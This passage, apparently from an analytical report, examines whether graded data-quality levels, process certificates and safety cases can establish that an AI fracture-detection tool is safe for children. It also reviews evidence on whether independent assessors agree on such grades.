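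IEC's specification comes closest to a data quality test. The manufacturer chooses from characteristics such as accuracy, completeness and representativeness (an annex describes 17), sets acceptance criteria and explains its choices. It must then verify every dataset and, if one fails, find out whether the data or the process was at fault. It must also document how the data cover the claimed population and the conditions of use. This last requirement is probably the most useful for the fracture tool. If the maker claimed the tool worked for patients of all ages but had hardly any images of children, it would have to document that gap, and an assessor could then question the claim.

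The weakness is that the manufacturer sets its own pass mark. The IEC defines data quality as the ability of data to meet "the manufacturer's requirements for a specified context". One manufacturer might require 50 examples of children's fractures and another 1,000, and both could report that their data had passed. The specification works only if someone outside the company reads the reasons for the threshold.

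ISO considers it important to set acceptance criteria at the start of development. Otherwise, a maker that had already seen its tool miss 8% of fractures might decide that 10% was acceptable.

IMDRF and ISO seem to differ over artificial data. ISO's draft allows test data to consist of real or synthetic patients, whereas IMDRF is unsure whether synthetic data can adequately substitute for human data in validation studies. IMDRF's caution seems right for this product. The maker could generate thousands of images of children's fractures, but without real examples to compare them with, nobody could tell whether the growth plates looked realistic. A related problem arises with augmentation, which means making altered copies of real images, such as IMDRF's example of rotating X-rays or changing their brightness. A maker could turn 40 children's fractures into 400 images this way and meet a minimum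 count of 100, although the images would still show only 40 injuries.

IMDRF also allows for gaps. If a manufacturer can't reasonably achieve adequate representation, it should tell users about the limitation and consider measures such as extra local testing or cautious labelling. This allowance is sensible for a rare disease but a poor excuse for a fracture tool, since broken wrists are common in children and some hospitals hold thousands of suitable images.

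Britain may change its own rules. MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), published in September, makes recommendations for a future framework, with chapters on proportionate regulation over a product's life, shared responsibility across the health system, and trust and transparency. In the foreword, the commission's chairs write that any technology "has to prove its worth", and ask for evidence of its benefits, safety and later consequences. They also want AI judged by its effect on everyone, not just the majority. A tool that did well on average because of its results in adults, but often missed fractures in children, would do badly by that principle. The recommendations won't bind manufacturers unless the government or the MHRA adopts them.

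### What a certificate attests

A manufacturer may also have a certificate for the way it manages data. Two parts of the international data quality standard cover processes. Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), is the more natural basis for an audit of the two, because it consists largely of requirements for establishing, maintaining and continually improving data quality. Part 4 (ISO/IEC, 2024) offers a framework of common steps, from planning and acquiring data to labelling, improving and retiring it.

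Both parts are written for organisations in general. ISO/IEC intends part 4 to apply "regardless of the type, size or nature" of the organisation, so part 4 can't specify how many children a fracture dataset needs. CEN adopted part 4 unchanged as a European standard in May 2025, but it would create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act only if it were also cited in the Official Journal.

Independent bodies, not ISO or IEC, carry out certification, typically by reading procedures, interviewing staff and checking a sample of records. France's national metrology and testing laboratory, LNE, has run a certification scheme since 2021 for the processes companies use to design, develop, evaluate and maintain AI systems. Such a certificate means that the process met the scheme's requirements when the auditors examined it, not that a particular dataset is good or a particular tool is safe.

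A buyer could easily confuse such a certificate with a product test or an official authorisation:

| | Certified process | Tested product | Authorised device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A certification body | The maker or an outside laboratory | A regulator or, in the EU, usually an authorised private assessor (a "notified body") |
| What they examine | How the company plans, checks and corrects its work | One version of the tool, on a particular set of images | The maker's evidence for a stated use, including its process and test results |
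| What a good result means | The company follows controlled procedures | The tool found a known share of the fractures in those images | The maker may sell the device for that use |
| What it leaves open | Whether the data include any children | How the tool performs on patients missing from the test | How it performs outside the stated use, or with a hospital's own staff and equipment |

A certified process is still useful, because a company that records the source of every image and analyses its failures is more likely to notice a gap and better able to trace a fault after an accident. But a test, unlike a process certificate, can put an upper limit on the tool's miss rate. Suppose the tool is tested on the 40 children's fractures from the earlier example and finds all of them. If the true miss rate were m, the chance of this would be (1 − m)⁴⁰, which falls below 5% only when m is above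 about 7%. The perfect result is therefore compatible with a tool that misses one child's fracture in 14. With 1,960 adult fractures and no misses, the same calculation gives a limit of about 0.15%, or one in 650.

IMDRF also separates external validation of the model from clinical evaluation, which covers the whole device, its users and their routine. The fracture tool's model might miss 5% of fractures in a laboratory test, but in an emergency department the number of patients sent home untreated would also depend on how often doctors and nurses looked carefully at images the tool had not marked.

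Certificates can use a different definition of risk from the one in ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices. ISO points out that general AI standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which suits business decisions. ISO 14971 defines it as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. A company could manage business risks such as lawsuits and delays well without estimating how many patients would be injured by missed fractures.

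### What practitioners say they do

The same study by Wang and colleagues provides the best recent evidence on how developers handle data quality under EU rules. Starting in November 2024, they sent an online survey to contacts at more than 50 organisations, asked them to pass it on, and posted it in professional communities. Of the 250 people who started the survey, 185 finished it. Those who finished were in 24 EU countries and included engineers, data scientists, labellers and managers.

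The survey covered the respondents' data quality work, the problems they met, their reasons for dealing with them, and the tools they used or wanted. Respondents could choose several answers to most questions:

| Question | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| What do you do? | Fill in missing values | 66% |
| | Align the data with the project's goals | 54% |
| | Check accuracy and reliability | 50% |
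| What problems do you have? | Missing critical values | 43% |
| | Lack of documentation | 41% |
| | Data privacy | 37% |
| | Incorrect values | 33% |
| | Bias | 30% |
| Why do you deal with them? | Possible effect on the model's performance | 68% |

The margins of error are about seven percentage points either way, so the ranking of the main problems is uncertain. The respondents aren't a random sample, and 29.5% worked for organisations with more than 1,000 employees. Small companies may well be in a worse position. The team did not ask people whether they complied with the law, because they might not have answered honestly. The survey therefore provides evidence about habits and difficulties, but it doesn't measure how many companies would pass an Article 10 assessment.

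The figure for documentation is the most worrying for a regulator, because every document in the table of medical requirements depends on good records. The most common activity, filling in missing values, also needs care because it often means estimating them from the other records. If the maker of the fracture tool replaced each missing age with the average age in its data, the age column would be complete, but every child with no recorded age would appear to be an adult.

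People who worked on fair representation of different groups were also more likely to report bias as a problem, with a correlation of 0.58. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because teams do such work where bias is most visible or hardest to fix, not because the work is useless. Teams that look for bias are also more likely to find it. A grade based on how few problems a company reported would therefore reward companies that hadn't looked for them.

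Respondents who worked with legal teams were familiar with an average of 3.8 aspects of the rules on personal data, against 1.9 for those who didn't. Wang and colleagues call such collaboration "transformative", but their data don't show that it caused the difference, since large companies and regulated industries tend to have both more lawyers and better-informed engineers. The questions were also about privacy, and a team could know the consent rules thoroughly without having considered whether its data adequately represent cases such as children's wrists.

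When asked what they wanted from data quality tools, 69 respondents chose automated validation and 68 chose regulatory compliance frameworks, the two most common choices. Many developers would evidently welcome a simpler way to show that their data are acceptable. Software can't supply the expert judgement needed to assess representativeness, although a recognised grade might look like the simpler way they want.

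### Would grades improve regulation?

One argument for graded evidence is that it would make assessors' work easier. At present each maker chooses its own measures and thresholds, so an assessor can't easily tell which dataset is better. One maker may submit 50 pages on 5,000 images from 12 hospitals, while another submits ten pages on 50,000 images from two. Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues argue in *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) that assessors need standards and metrics to judge trustworthiness "objectively and comparatively" across different systems.

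One of their examples is IEEE P7001, a standard with measurable levels of transparency for each of five groups of stakeholders. Engineers can use it to specify the level a system must reach before they build it, or to assess the level an existing system has reached. But transparency is easier to grade than data quality. An assessor can check whether a system gives its user an explanation by examining the system, but to check whether the fracture data have adequate coverage, the assessor also has to know which patients the tool will be used on.

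Grades could also keep the burden in proportion to the possible harm, as the levels in aviation do. Medical regulators in the EU and the US already sort whole devices into classes by risk, and a higher class generally means closer scrutiny before sale. In each case the level determines how much evidence the maker must produce, and nobody treats a device's class as proof that it is safe.

One argument against accepting a level as proof is that assessors could apply it to patients the data doesn't cover. If a regulator accepted any dataset at level 3, the maker of the fracture tool could earn that level for its adult data, then apply to extend the tool to children. A busy assessor might not ask which patients the level referred to. Makers would also have little reason to improve their data beyond the pass mark, and those just below it would probably fix whatever was cheapest. The regulator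 would be relying on thresholds that nobody has tied to the performance of trained models, at least for medical data.

Supporters could reply that case-by-case judgement can also fail, because assessors differ in experience. One who has never worked with children's X-rays may not think to ask about growth plates. A scale that required a count for every age group would prompt the question each time. This is a good argument for a common list of things to report, but such a list doesn't require combining the answers into a single level.

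It seems safer for regulators to use required levels to decide how closely to examine the data. For a low-risk tool, an assessor might accept the maker's own counts of images by age, diagnosis and hospital. For the fracture tool, the regulator could also require an outside team to reread a sample of the labels, and ask for the miss rate in each age group. The maker would have to submit the underlying figures in both cases, so the fracture tool's assessor could still see that the data included only 40 fractures in children.

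## How does a data level enter a safety case?

A count of 40 children's fractures is evidence only if someone explains what it shows about the tool's safety. Developers give such explanations in a safety case, a document in which they argue that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The practice began in the nuclear industry in the 1950s. Laher, Brackstone and colleagues note in *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems* (2022) that two NHS standards for health software already require a safety case. One standard applies to the manufacturer and the other to the organisation deploying the product.

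A safety case has four main parts:

- Claims are statements that may be true or false, such as "the tool marks at least 95% of wrist fractures in children".
- Evidence is what the developer offers in support, such as the results of a test on 500 fractures.
- The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, for example because the test patients resemble those in emergency departments.
- Assumptions are statements that the case relies on without proving them, such as "hospitals record patients' ages correctly".

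Habli, Hawkins and Kelly (2010) point out in *Software safety* that safety arguments are rarely deductive, so the conclusion is only probable even if every premise is true. A reader's confidence in the conclusion should therefore depend on how trustworthy the premises are and how strongly they support it. A data level used as a premise can be accurate and still support a safety claim only weakly.

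### From the hazard to the data

AMLAS, a method from the University of York, gives developers templates for the safety argument. In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) divide the work into six stages, the third of which is data management. AMLAS covers only the machine-learning component, so developers must already know the hazards of the whole system and how much risk is acceptable.

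Hawkins and colleagues begin by turning a hazard into safety requirements for the model. For the fracture tool, the hazard is that a child goes home with an untreated fracture. The maker works out how the model could contribute to this, given who else looks at the X-ray, and then sets requirements for performance and robustness. It might require the model to mark at least 95% of fractures in every two-year age band, even when the wrist is rotated by up to 15 degrees. Hawkins and colleagues expect such figures to reflect what human experts achieve and how closely somebody checks the model's output.

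The data requirements follow from these safety requirements. They must cover relevance, completeness, balance and accuracy, and the developer must explain in writing why data that meet them would make it possible to build a model that meets the safety requirements. As an example of a missing balance requirement, Hawkins and colleagues describe a model for detecting acute kidney failure whose training data were 93.6% male. They also cite a study of eye scans in which the same model made 30% fewer errors after three specialists settled the labels by discussion instead of by majority vote. A developer's reported error rate may therefore depend a good deal on how it settles disagreements over labels.

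Teams then collect three separate datasets. Developers build the model with development data and compare versions of it with internal test data. A team with a different mindset gathers verification data, which should include cases hard enough to make the model fail. For the fracture tool, these cases might include faint fractures in toddlers and X-rays taken through a plaster cast. The developers must not see the verification data, because they could train the model to avoid those particular failures without fixing the general weakness. A log records the developers' decisions about the data, such as how they filled in missing values.

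The developer then validates the data against the requirements. In one example from Hawkins and colleagues, a system has to recognise 43 road signs at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and with eight degrees of obstruction, which makes 16,856 combinations. They accept that most practical datasets will have gaps, but the developer has to find the empty combinations and explain why they don't matter. This is realistic, though it gives the developer considerable freedom to dismiss gaps.

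### The argument for the fracture tool

For a version of the tool that works on children, the relevant part of the safety case could look like this (all the figures are invented):

- **Top claim:** the tool is safe enough for patients aged 2 to 15 in emergency departments.
  - **Claim about the model:** it marks at least 95% of fractures in every two-year age band.
    - **Claim about the data:** the data are sufficient for building and verifying such a model.
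      - The data requirements are the right ones.
      - The data meet those requirements.

Test results support the claim about the model directly. The claim about the data gives the reader grounds for trusting the model and the test. Its last part has four sub-claims:

| Sub-claim | Requirement | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Images come from the types of X-ray machine that buyers use | Machine types in the image files, compared with a list from ten hospitals | Other buyers have similar machines |
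| Completeness | Every age band appears with every listed type of fracture, and at least five hospitals supplied images | Table of counts, with a reason for each empty cell | The list of fracture types is complete |
| Balance | The verification data include at least 60 fractures in each age band | Counts of separate injuries, excluding altered copies of images | The recorded ages are right |
| Accuracy | Labels match the patients' actual injuries | Readings by two paediatric radiologists, plus later X-rays for a sample of "no fracture" images | The later X-rays would reveal a missed break |

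The figure of 60 comes from the claim about the model. Even if the tool found all of 50 fractures in an age band, its true miss rate could still be almost 6%, by the same calculation as for the 40 children's fractures. The earlier criteria's minimum of 50 fractures per age band therefore can't support a claim of 95%. That claim needs at least 59 fractures, and more if the tool misses any. Somebody who had to justify the data requirements would probably notice that 50 is too few, but somebody who only checked the data against the minimum would not.

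### Where "level 3" could stand

If the maker adds the statement "the data reached level 3", its place in the argument depends on what the level rates. A level that rates measured properties can be evidence for the sub-claims its criteria cover. For example, if the criteria cover complete fields and label agreement, the level supports part of the accuracy claim but is not evidence of completeness in the AMLAS sense.

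A level for the process belongs further down in the safety case. Habli and colleagues, who share Redmill's doubt that a good process ensures a reliable product, recommend using process evidence to show that other evidence is trustworthy. For a software test, that could mean showing that the testers were independent of the designers and that each test traces back to a safety requirement. Similarly, a high process level would be a reason to believe the fracture tool's table of counts, whatever the counts were.

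Since good data don't guarantee a good tool, the maker would need at least these further premises to get from "the data reached level 3" to "the tool is safe enough for children":

1. The assessor gave level 3 to the children's data separately, for use in emergency departments.
2. The criteria for level 3 are strict enough for a tool that must find 95% of fractures in each age band.
3. The model learned what it should from the data, as tests on independent images of children confirm.
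4. A tool that finds 95% of fractures leaves an acceptable risk once doctors and nurses use it, even if they look less carefully at images it hasn't marked.
5. Patients, equipment and routines will stay close enough to those in the tests, or somebody will notice when they change.

The original 40,000 images fail at the first premise because hardly any show children. Even with excellent data on children, the maker could fail at the fourth. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* makes the related criticism that assurance cases for diagnostic AI help to show that the AI function is safe but don't fully address how clinicians interact with it. Paterson, Ryan and colleagues at York later proposed a broader approach in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), which starts from the whole system and considers ethical issues such as privacy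 alongside safety.

### Finding the requirements and checking them

The completeness claim is only as reliable as the list of features it is based on. The certification proposal by Picard and colleagues includes a way to draw up that list. Their example is a system that reads light signals for trains, a function that would need SIL 4. They follow the light from the signal to the camera and ask what could change the image on the way. This identifies features that would not be found in the system's specification, such as track banking and camera vibration. They warn that features irrelevant to a human driver, such as temperature, may matter to a model.

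The maker of the fracture tool could trace the X-rays from the tube through the wrist to the detector and the image file. The wrist is on that path, so somebody would have to ask how wrists differ, and age would probably come up. This seems more reliable than asking a team to think of everything relevant.

Picard and colleagues propose three documents. A general standard, with about 50 recommendations in its first version, applies to any dataset for a critical system. A specification sets the requirements for one dataset, and a verification plan gives a procedure for checking each requirement. Experts in the application, the recording equipment and machine learning work on the documents together. They must write the plan before anyone creates the dataset, because a check may need extra information. For example, a program needs the time and place of each train image to check that the images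 cover the right range of sun heights.

In that check, the program counts the images in each range of sun height and compares the counts with the specified distribution. The error for each range must not exceed 10%. If this means ten percentage points, a range that should supply 8% of the images could be empty and still pass. If it means a tenth of the specified share, that range must supply at least 7.2%. The difference would be crucial for children's age bands, each of which may account for only a few per cent of a department's patients. Picard and colleagues illustrate the check but report no results from it, so the method is plausible but has no demonstrated benefit.

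*Operationalizing Assurance Cases for Data Scientists* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) focuses more on how developers produce the evidence. The team, led by the Fraunhofer software engineering institute IESE, built a tool called pyAC around notebooks, which are documents that combine text, program code and results. Data scientists already use notebooks every day, while most safety-case software is meant for safety engineers.

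The demonstration concerns a claim about the quality of test data, which Jöckel and colleagues divide into three parts: developers haven't used the data to build the model, the inputs represent the intended use, and the labels are correct. They then work through the third part for a set of traffic-sign images. An algorithm picks out labels that are probably wrong, and a person checks them and corrects any errors. The notebook records the steps, the versions of the data and model, and a conclusion about how far the result supports the claim. An outside assessor can inspect the code and reproduce the result.

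This would be clearly better than the maker merely stating that it had checked the labels. However, Jöckel and colleagues illustrate the approach without evaluating it. They don't report how many wrong labels they found or whether the tool saved time. The algorithm also relies on a model's predictions to find suspicious labels. If that model missed the same faint fractures as the radiologists, the algorithm would have no basis for flagging those labels.

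### Experience with healthcare products

Laher and colleagues held three one-hour workshops with each of two manufacturers to review AMLAS. One had developed a tool that acts as a second reader of mammograms, and the other a tool that identifies patients at high risk of needing unplanned care. Both accepted the general approach and thought they could follow the first stage, but neither had set explicit safety requirements for the relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance of its data.

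Both manufacturers relied heavily on performance figures and assumed that good figures meant safety. One wanted a ROC-AUC above 0.80, but a fracture tool could reach that figure overall while missing many fractures in toddlers, if few toddlers were in the test data. Both took their data from partner healthcare organisations, which have records only of patients who attended. One warned that more verification data might be hard to obtain. It also thought that engineers might see safety work as a distraction from their main job.

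The review concluded that AMLAS is suitable for healthcare if manufacturers have extra guidance, but this is weak evidence in its favour. Laher and colleagues studied only two companies, and asked about their practices without having them complete a safety case. The team included one of AMLAS's developers and employees of two health technology companies, and the programme that developed AMLAS funded the work. The gaps they found are more convincing than the favourable conclusion, since nobody on the team had an obvious interest in finding them.

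The extra guidance appeared on the NHS Digital website and dates, in its current form, from February 2023. NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* adds several points that affect data:

- Clinicians should help to judge whether the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.
- High overall performance doesn't establish safety, particularly for rare conditions with few examples.
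- Manufacturers should consider bias explicitly under all four headings, and shouldn't assume that past data from the target hospital are unbiased.
- The model needs a safety requirement for data drift, which is a change between the training data and the data it meets in use.
- The manufacturer and the hospital should agree who monitors the product and who manages changes.

The point about drift resolves a question the workshops left open because participants couldn't agree which of the four headings it belonged under. The clinician is probably the most useful addition for the fracture tool, since a paediatric radiologist would know to ask about growth plates. NHS Digital doesn't specify how many examples of a rare condition are enough, so its guidance improves the questions more than the thresholds.

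Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, applied AMLAS principles to the AI Clinician, a research system for treating sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The system recommends doses of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. They defined four dangerous decisions, such as giving little or no treatment to a patient with very low blood pressure, and retrained the system with a penalty for each. In 984,269 recorded situations, doctors had made one of these decisions 21,489 times. The original system recommended one 20,079 times and the retrained system 18,929 times, 12% less often than the doctors.

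The team could expect some improvement, because it penalised the same decisions that it later counted. The doctors may also have had reasons that the records don't contain. Festor and colleagues call their approach necessary but not sufficient. The study still shows why a safety argument needs enough data on each danger. One of the four dangers could arise in only 661 of the situations, and it was the only one for which the original system wasn't significantly safer than the doctors. An overall count of almost a million situations would have hidden how little evidence there was about that danger.

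A hospital may also need its own safety case for a product already on sale. In *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis*, Jia, Verrill and colleagues started with the workflow in UK hospitals that were using an approved product, analysed the hazards and built the safety case from that analysis. The manufacturer's data level could be one piece of evidence in such a case, but it couldn't replace the hospital's knowledge of who reads which image and when.

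### Is an argument better than a level?

The main advantage of an argument is that readers can see its assumptions and reasoning. If the fracture tool's case assumes that a radiologist will read every X-ray within a day, a hospital without weekend cover can see that the case doesn't apply to it, which it couldn't tell from "Level 3" alone. A scale's designers presumably had reasons to think their criteria were sufficient, but users of the level rarely see those reasons. Even DO-178B, for years the main standard for aircraft software, gave little or no explanation of how its objectives contributed to safety.

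Safety arguments take a lot of work to write and to read, however. *Ergo, SMIRK is safe* applies AMLAS to an emergency braking system and reports that following the method produces 34 separate pieces of safety evidence. A large manufacturer can do that work more easily than a small one. A hospital choosing between five fracture tools can compare their levels in a minute, but it might need weeks and a safety engineer to compare five safety cases, each with its own claims and assumptions.

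A more serious problem is that the developer writes the case and wants it to succeed. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), which favours safety cases, acknowledges criticism that they can give a false sense of assurance because adequate ones are hard to write and review. The maker of the fracture tool could justify a gap in its data by writing that children's bones break in much the same places as adults'. This might satisfy a software engineer but not a paediatric radiologist. A fixed criterion of 60 fractures per age band is harder to avoid with an argument like this.

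Scales reduce this bias because their criteria exist before the maker knows its results, though a maker can still choose a favourable scale or a narrow use. A safety case can have the same protection if the developer sets the data requirements and checks in advance, as Picard and colleagues propose, and if someone independent is assigned to look for counterexamples.

Kelly (2014), in *Software Certification*, considers it sensible to combine standards with assurance cases, because standards conflict with one another and people who rely on a case alone ignore the experience that standards contain. This seems right for data levels too. A required level can determine how much evidence the case needs, as in the DSAL scale. An achieved level can then summarise some of that evidence, provided the case supplies the missing premises and states which dataset, patients and criteria the level refers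 to.

For a low-risk product, the full argument may not be worth the effort, and a level with a clear statement of use could be enough. For the fracture tool, the five premises above would fit on one page. A hospital could compare such pages from several makers almost as easily as it could compare levels, and would learn far more from them. The comparison would still depend on the reader's judgement. Habli and colleagues accept that deciding how much assurance an argument provides is always subjective.

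## Would two assessors give the same grade?

If one competent assessor would give a set of X-rays level 3 and another would give it level 2, the level a hospital relies on depends on the assessor as well as the data. Researchers have tested several graded scales for this problem, but hardly ever scales for data.

### How to test agreement

To test a scale's reliability, researchers have two or more assessors grade the same material separately, then compare the grades they gave before any discussion. *Benchmarking Kappa for Software Process Assessment Reliability Studies* (El Emam, 1998) gives rules for doing this with software projects. The assessors attend the same interviews and read the same documents, leaving the documents in the order they found them. They record their own ratings before meeting to agree on a final one.

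The usual statistic for agreement between assessors is kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and in its basic form counts only exact matches. Suppose one assessor gives three datasets levels 4, 3 and 2, and another gives them 3, 2 and 1. They rank the datasets identically but never give the same grade. If a product needs level 3, the second dataset passes with one assessor and fails with the other. Some versions of another common statistic, the intraclass correlation coefficient, would treat these grades as perfectly consistent, so it matters which statistic and version a study used.

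Such tests are easier than real assessments, in which each assessor decides whom to interview and which files to open. El Emam acknowledges that the tests measure the reliability of ratings, not of whole assessments. One assessor of the fracture tool might ask how many images show children and another might not, but a test that showed both of them the answer would not reveal this difference.

### Agreement on datasets and their documentation

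No published study seems to have tested whether independent assessors would choose the same AISL, DSAL or European health-data label. In a worked example, different readings of the DSAL definitions put the fracture tool anywhere from DSAL 0 to DSAL 3, which suggests that assessors could disagree widely. Surve and colleagues leave the question open for their own scale of AI governance. Their software always turns the same scores into the same level, but people supply those scores and may disagree on them.

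The closest test is *The State of Data Curation at NeurIPS* (Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues, 2024), which graded the documentation of 60 datasets published at a leading machine-learning conference. Its rubric has 18 elements, including representativeness. Reviewers pass or fail each element against a minimum standard, then grade those that pass for excellence. In the last round, four reviewers graded 30 datasets, with two reviewers per dataset. The median intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) was 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement.

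This is a very good result, but the conditions were favourable. The reviewers could read each other's scores, discuss them and change their own, and the published figure seems to include those changes. The figure also describes the average of two reviewers' scores. For one reviewer working alone, the standard conversion gives 0.90/(2 − 0.90), or about 0.82. The team had already completed a training round and four rounds of grading, and had revised the criteria for 13 of the 18 elements. An earlier paper, *Machine Learning Data Practices through a Data Curation Lens* (Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues, 2024), reported that some terms meant different things in machine learning and in data curation, and that the concepts left a lot of room for interpretation. The result therefore shows that people who have worked on a rubric together can apply it consistently, but a hospital needs consistency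 from assessors who have never met. A good documentation score also doesn't show that a dataset suits the hospital's patients, because a dataset could earn one by stating clearly that it contains no children.

*Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) describes a similar exercise with model cards, short descriptions of trained models. Kappa was 0.59 on one set of 15 cards and, after the team had clarified its questions, 0.73 on 15 new cards. One author then rated the full collection alone.

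### The SPICE trials

The best evidence on process levels comes from SPICE, a project in the 1990s to write an international standard for assessing software processes. *Interrater agreement in SPICE-based assessments* (El Emam, Goldenson and colleagues, 1996) describes the project as unique in software engineering because researchers ran trials of the standard before its adoption. Assessors rated each practice as not, partially, largely or fully adequate.

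El Emam pooled four of the studies, in which professional assessors rated processes from 19 projects at seven European organisations. Of the 75 sets of ratings, four were too lopsided to give a kappa, and El Emam excluded another because one assessor was extremely biased. The remaining 70 had a median kappa of 0.62, with quartiles of 0.44 and 0.78.

If the assessors used all four grades equally often, they would agree on a quarter of their ratings by chance. A kappa of 0.62 would then mean agreement on 0.25 + 0.62 × 0.75, or about 71%, of the practices. A kappa at the lower quartile would mean agreement on 58%. If their disagreements were independent, two assessors who agreed 71% of the time would give identical grades on all five dimensions of a dataset less than one time in five.

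These are respectable figures for a judgement of this kind, although they exclude the case a buyer would most want to know about. El Emam calls values from 0.63 to 0.78 "substantial", but only relative to the other assessments in the trials. Nobody had worked out how much agreement a buyer needs before awarding a contract based on a rating.

Agreement also varied between processes. In *Assessor Agreement in Rating SPICE Processes*, El Emam, Briand and Smith (1996) had two independent assessors rate 21 examples of 15 processes, and agreement on six of the 15 fell below the team's minimum. Fusaro, El Emam and Smith (1997) looked at the practices behind the capability levels and found generally high agreement, with one clear exception. A scale can therefore have high average agreement and still include an item that assessors cannot rate consistently. Coverage might well be such an item on a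 data scale.

### PROBAST and judgements about patients

PROBAST is closer to data quality. Medical reviewers use this tool to rate the risk that flaws in a study have distorted the reported performance of a prediction model. One of its four domains, "participants", covers the source of the data and the choice of patients. The reviewer rates each domain as low, high or unclear risk, and the worst domain determines the overall rating.

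Kaiser, Pfahlberg and colleagues (2023), in *Inter-Rater Agreement in Assessing Risk of Bias in Melanoma Prediction Studies*, had six people rate 42 studies. The raters assessed the first 20 with only the published instructions. They then had two training sessions, spent eight hours discussing their disagreements and received a manual with decision rules for melanoma studies, before rating the other 22. The table gives the averages over all pairs of raters:

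| Domain | Same rating, before → after | AC₁, before → after | Kappa, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 53% → 62% | 0.36 → 0.46 | 0.17 → 0.40 |
| Predictors | 47% → 49% | 0.28 → 0.30 | 0.02 → 0.17 |
| Outcome | 64% → 81% | 0.53 → 0.78 | 0.18 → 0.31 |
| Analysis | 40% → 52% | 0.14 → 0.30 | 0.13 → 0.29 |
| Overall | 38% → 61% | 0.10 → 0.47 | 0.13 → 0.26 |

AC₁ also corrects for chance, but it drops less than kappa when most ratings fall into one category. After training, 85% of the ratings for "outcome" were "low", and kappa was only 0.31 even though raters gave the same rating 81% of the time.

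Before the training, PROBAST was barely usable for an overall grade. Agreement on that grade varied widely between pairs of raters, with AC₁ ranging from −0.27 to 0.87. The training seems to have helped, but there was no untrained group for comparison, so practice may explain part of the improvement. Kaiser and colleagues considered the improvement across all six raters negligible for "participants", the domain most relevant to the fracture tool. One rater's agreement with the group's consensus on that domain fell from 0.26 to 0.07.

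The problem extends beyond melanoma. Langenhuijsen, Janse and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic metareview of prediction studies demonstrates stable trends in bias*, collected PROBAST scores from 139 reviews and found kappas of only 0.04 to 0.26 for the domains. Experienced reviewers who decide beforehand how to read the questions can agree much more closely on the overall rating, but often most studies get the same rating. Pinto Neto and Pinho (2026), in *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers*, rated 259 of 264 studies as high risk, so two reviewers could agree on nearly all of them by chance.

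### Words that two people can read differently

Agreement in the melanoma experiment was highest for "outcome", where doctors have an established definition of the disease, and lower where raters needed more judgement. Published levels often rely on words such as "sufficient", "properly examine" and "without bias", which leave much of the definition to the assessor:

| Wording | What two assessors could dispute |
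|---|---|
| The data are "sufficient" for each case | How many examples are enough |
| Developers "properly examine" the risks | What counts as an examination, and who has to do it |
| The sample is "without bias" | Which patients the sample should resemble, and how closely |
| Every pair of values occurs in the data | Very little, once they have the same list of attributes and values |
| Automated tests cover at least 20% of the code | Very little, if they use the same software |

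PROBAST has the same difficulty. In *Supplementary material 3 PROBAST (prediction model risk of bias assessment tool) statement*, the two questions about participants ask whether the data sources and all inclusions and exclusions were "appropriate". The SPICE grades also leave a gap. A "partially adequate" practice does little to satisfy its purpose and a "largely adequate" one largely satisfies it, so a practice that half satisfies its purpose fits neither description.

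A rule that assessors can check may still be weak. For example, two assessors would agree that a dataset with only one image for each pair of values satisfies the pairwise rule.

### A criterion that two people can check

Suppose a scale requires that "the test data contain sufficient images of children's fractures, without bias towards particular hospitals". For the fracture tool, a version that two people could check might read as follows (the thresholds are invented):

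1. Use the version of the test set named in the assessment.
2. Calculate each patient's age from the date of birth and the date of the X-ray. Leave out records that lack either date.
3. Count a fracture only if two paediatric radiologists, reading separately, both marked it, or if a third confirmed it where they differed.
4. Count each injury once, however many views or altered copies the set contains.
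5. The data meet the criterion if each two-year age band from 2 to 15 has at least 60 fractures from at least five hospitals, and no hospital supplies more than 40% of the fractures in any band.

Suppose the band for ages 6 and 7 has 66 images labelled "fracture", of which four are second views of an injury already in the set and three are copies with altered brightness. Under the original wording, one assessor could count all 66 and pass the band, while another could exclude those seven, count 59 and fail it for being one short of the minimum of 60. Under the new wording, both should count 59 and fail the band.

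The rewrite moves most of the judgement to the person who chose 60 fractures and 40%, who must still justify those numbers. A fixed rule also can't anticipate every problem. If the maker had discarded every X-ray taken through a plaster cast, the data could still pass all five steps, whereas an assessor answering PROBAST's vague question about exclusions might notice. It seems best to grade what can be counted and keep an open question that the assessor answers with written reasons instead of a score.

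### Self-assessment and its remedies

Vague wording does more harm when the assessor benefits from a high grade. The fracture tool's maker may know that hospitals will consider only products at level 3. If the criterion uses the word "sufficient", the maker's data manager can decide in the company's favour without stating anything false. A second employee may well agree, so a high kappa within the company would not reveal the problem. Under both the European label and HDR UK's framework, data holders mostly assign their own grades.

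There is little direct evidence on how much self-assessment distorts grades. El Emam and colleagues attributed three of their six weak results to systematic bias by either an internal or an external assessor. Their 21 examples are too few to show which group is more reliable, but the finding is a reason not to assume that the external assessor's grade is correct.

An outside assessor has no product to sell but may want the maker's next contract, and the maker can look for a lenient assessor. Having a colleague join the assessment may not make the grade much more repeatable. El Emam assumed that teams of two would give more repeatable ratings than individuals. *Agreement testing of AMSTAR-PF, a tool for quality appraisal of systematic reviews* reports a trial in which 14 people appraised eight medical reviews. For the overall rating, agreement between different pairs was 0.46, the same as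 between individuals, although the estimate for pairs was very uncertain (0.17 to 0.74). Kaiser and colleagues warn that each group of raters develops its own standard through discussion, so high agreement in one group doesn't mean another would give the same ratings. Two assessors from different firms would therefore be a better check than two from the same office.

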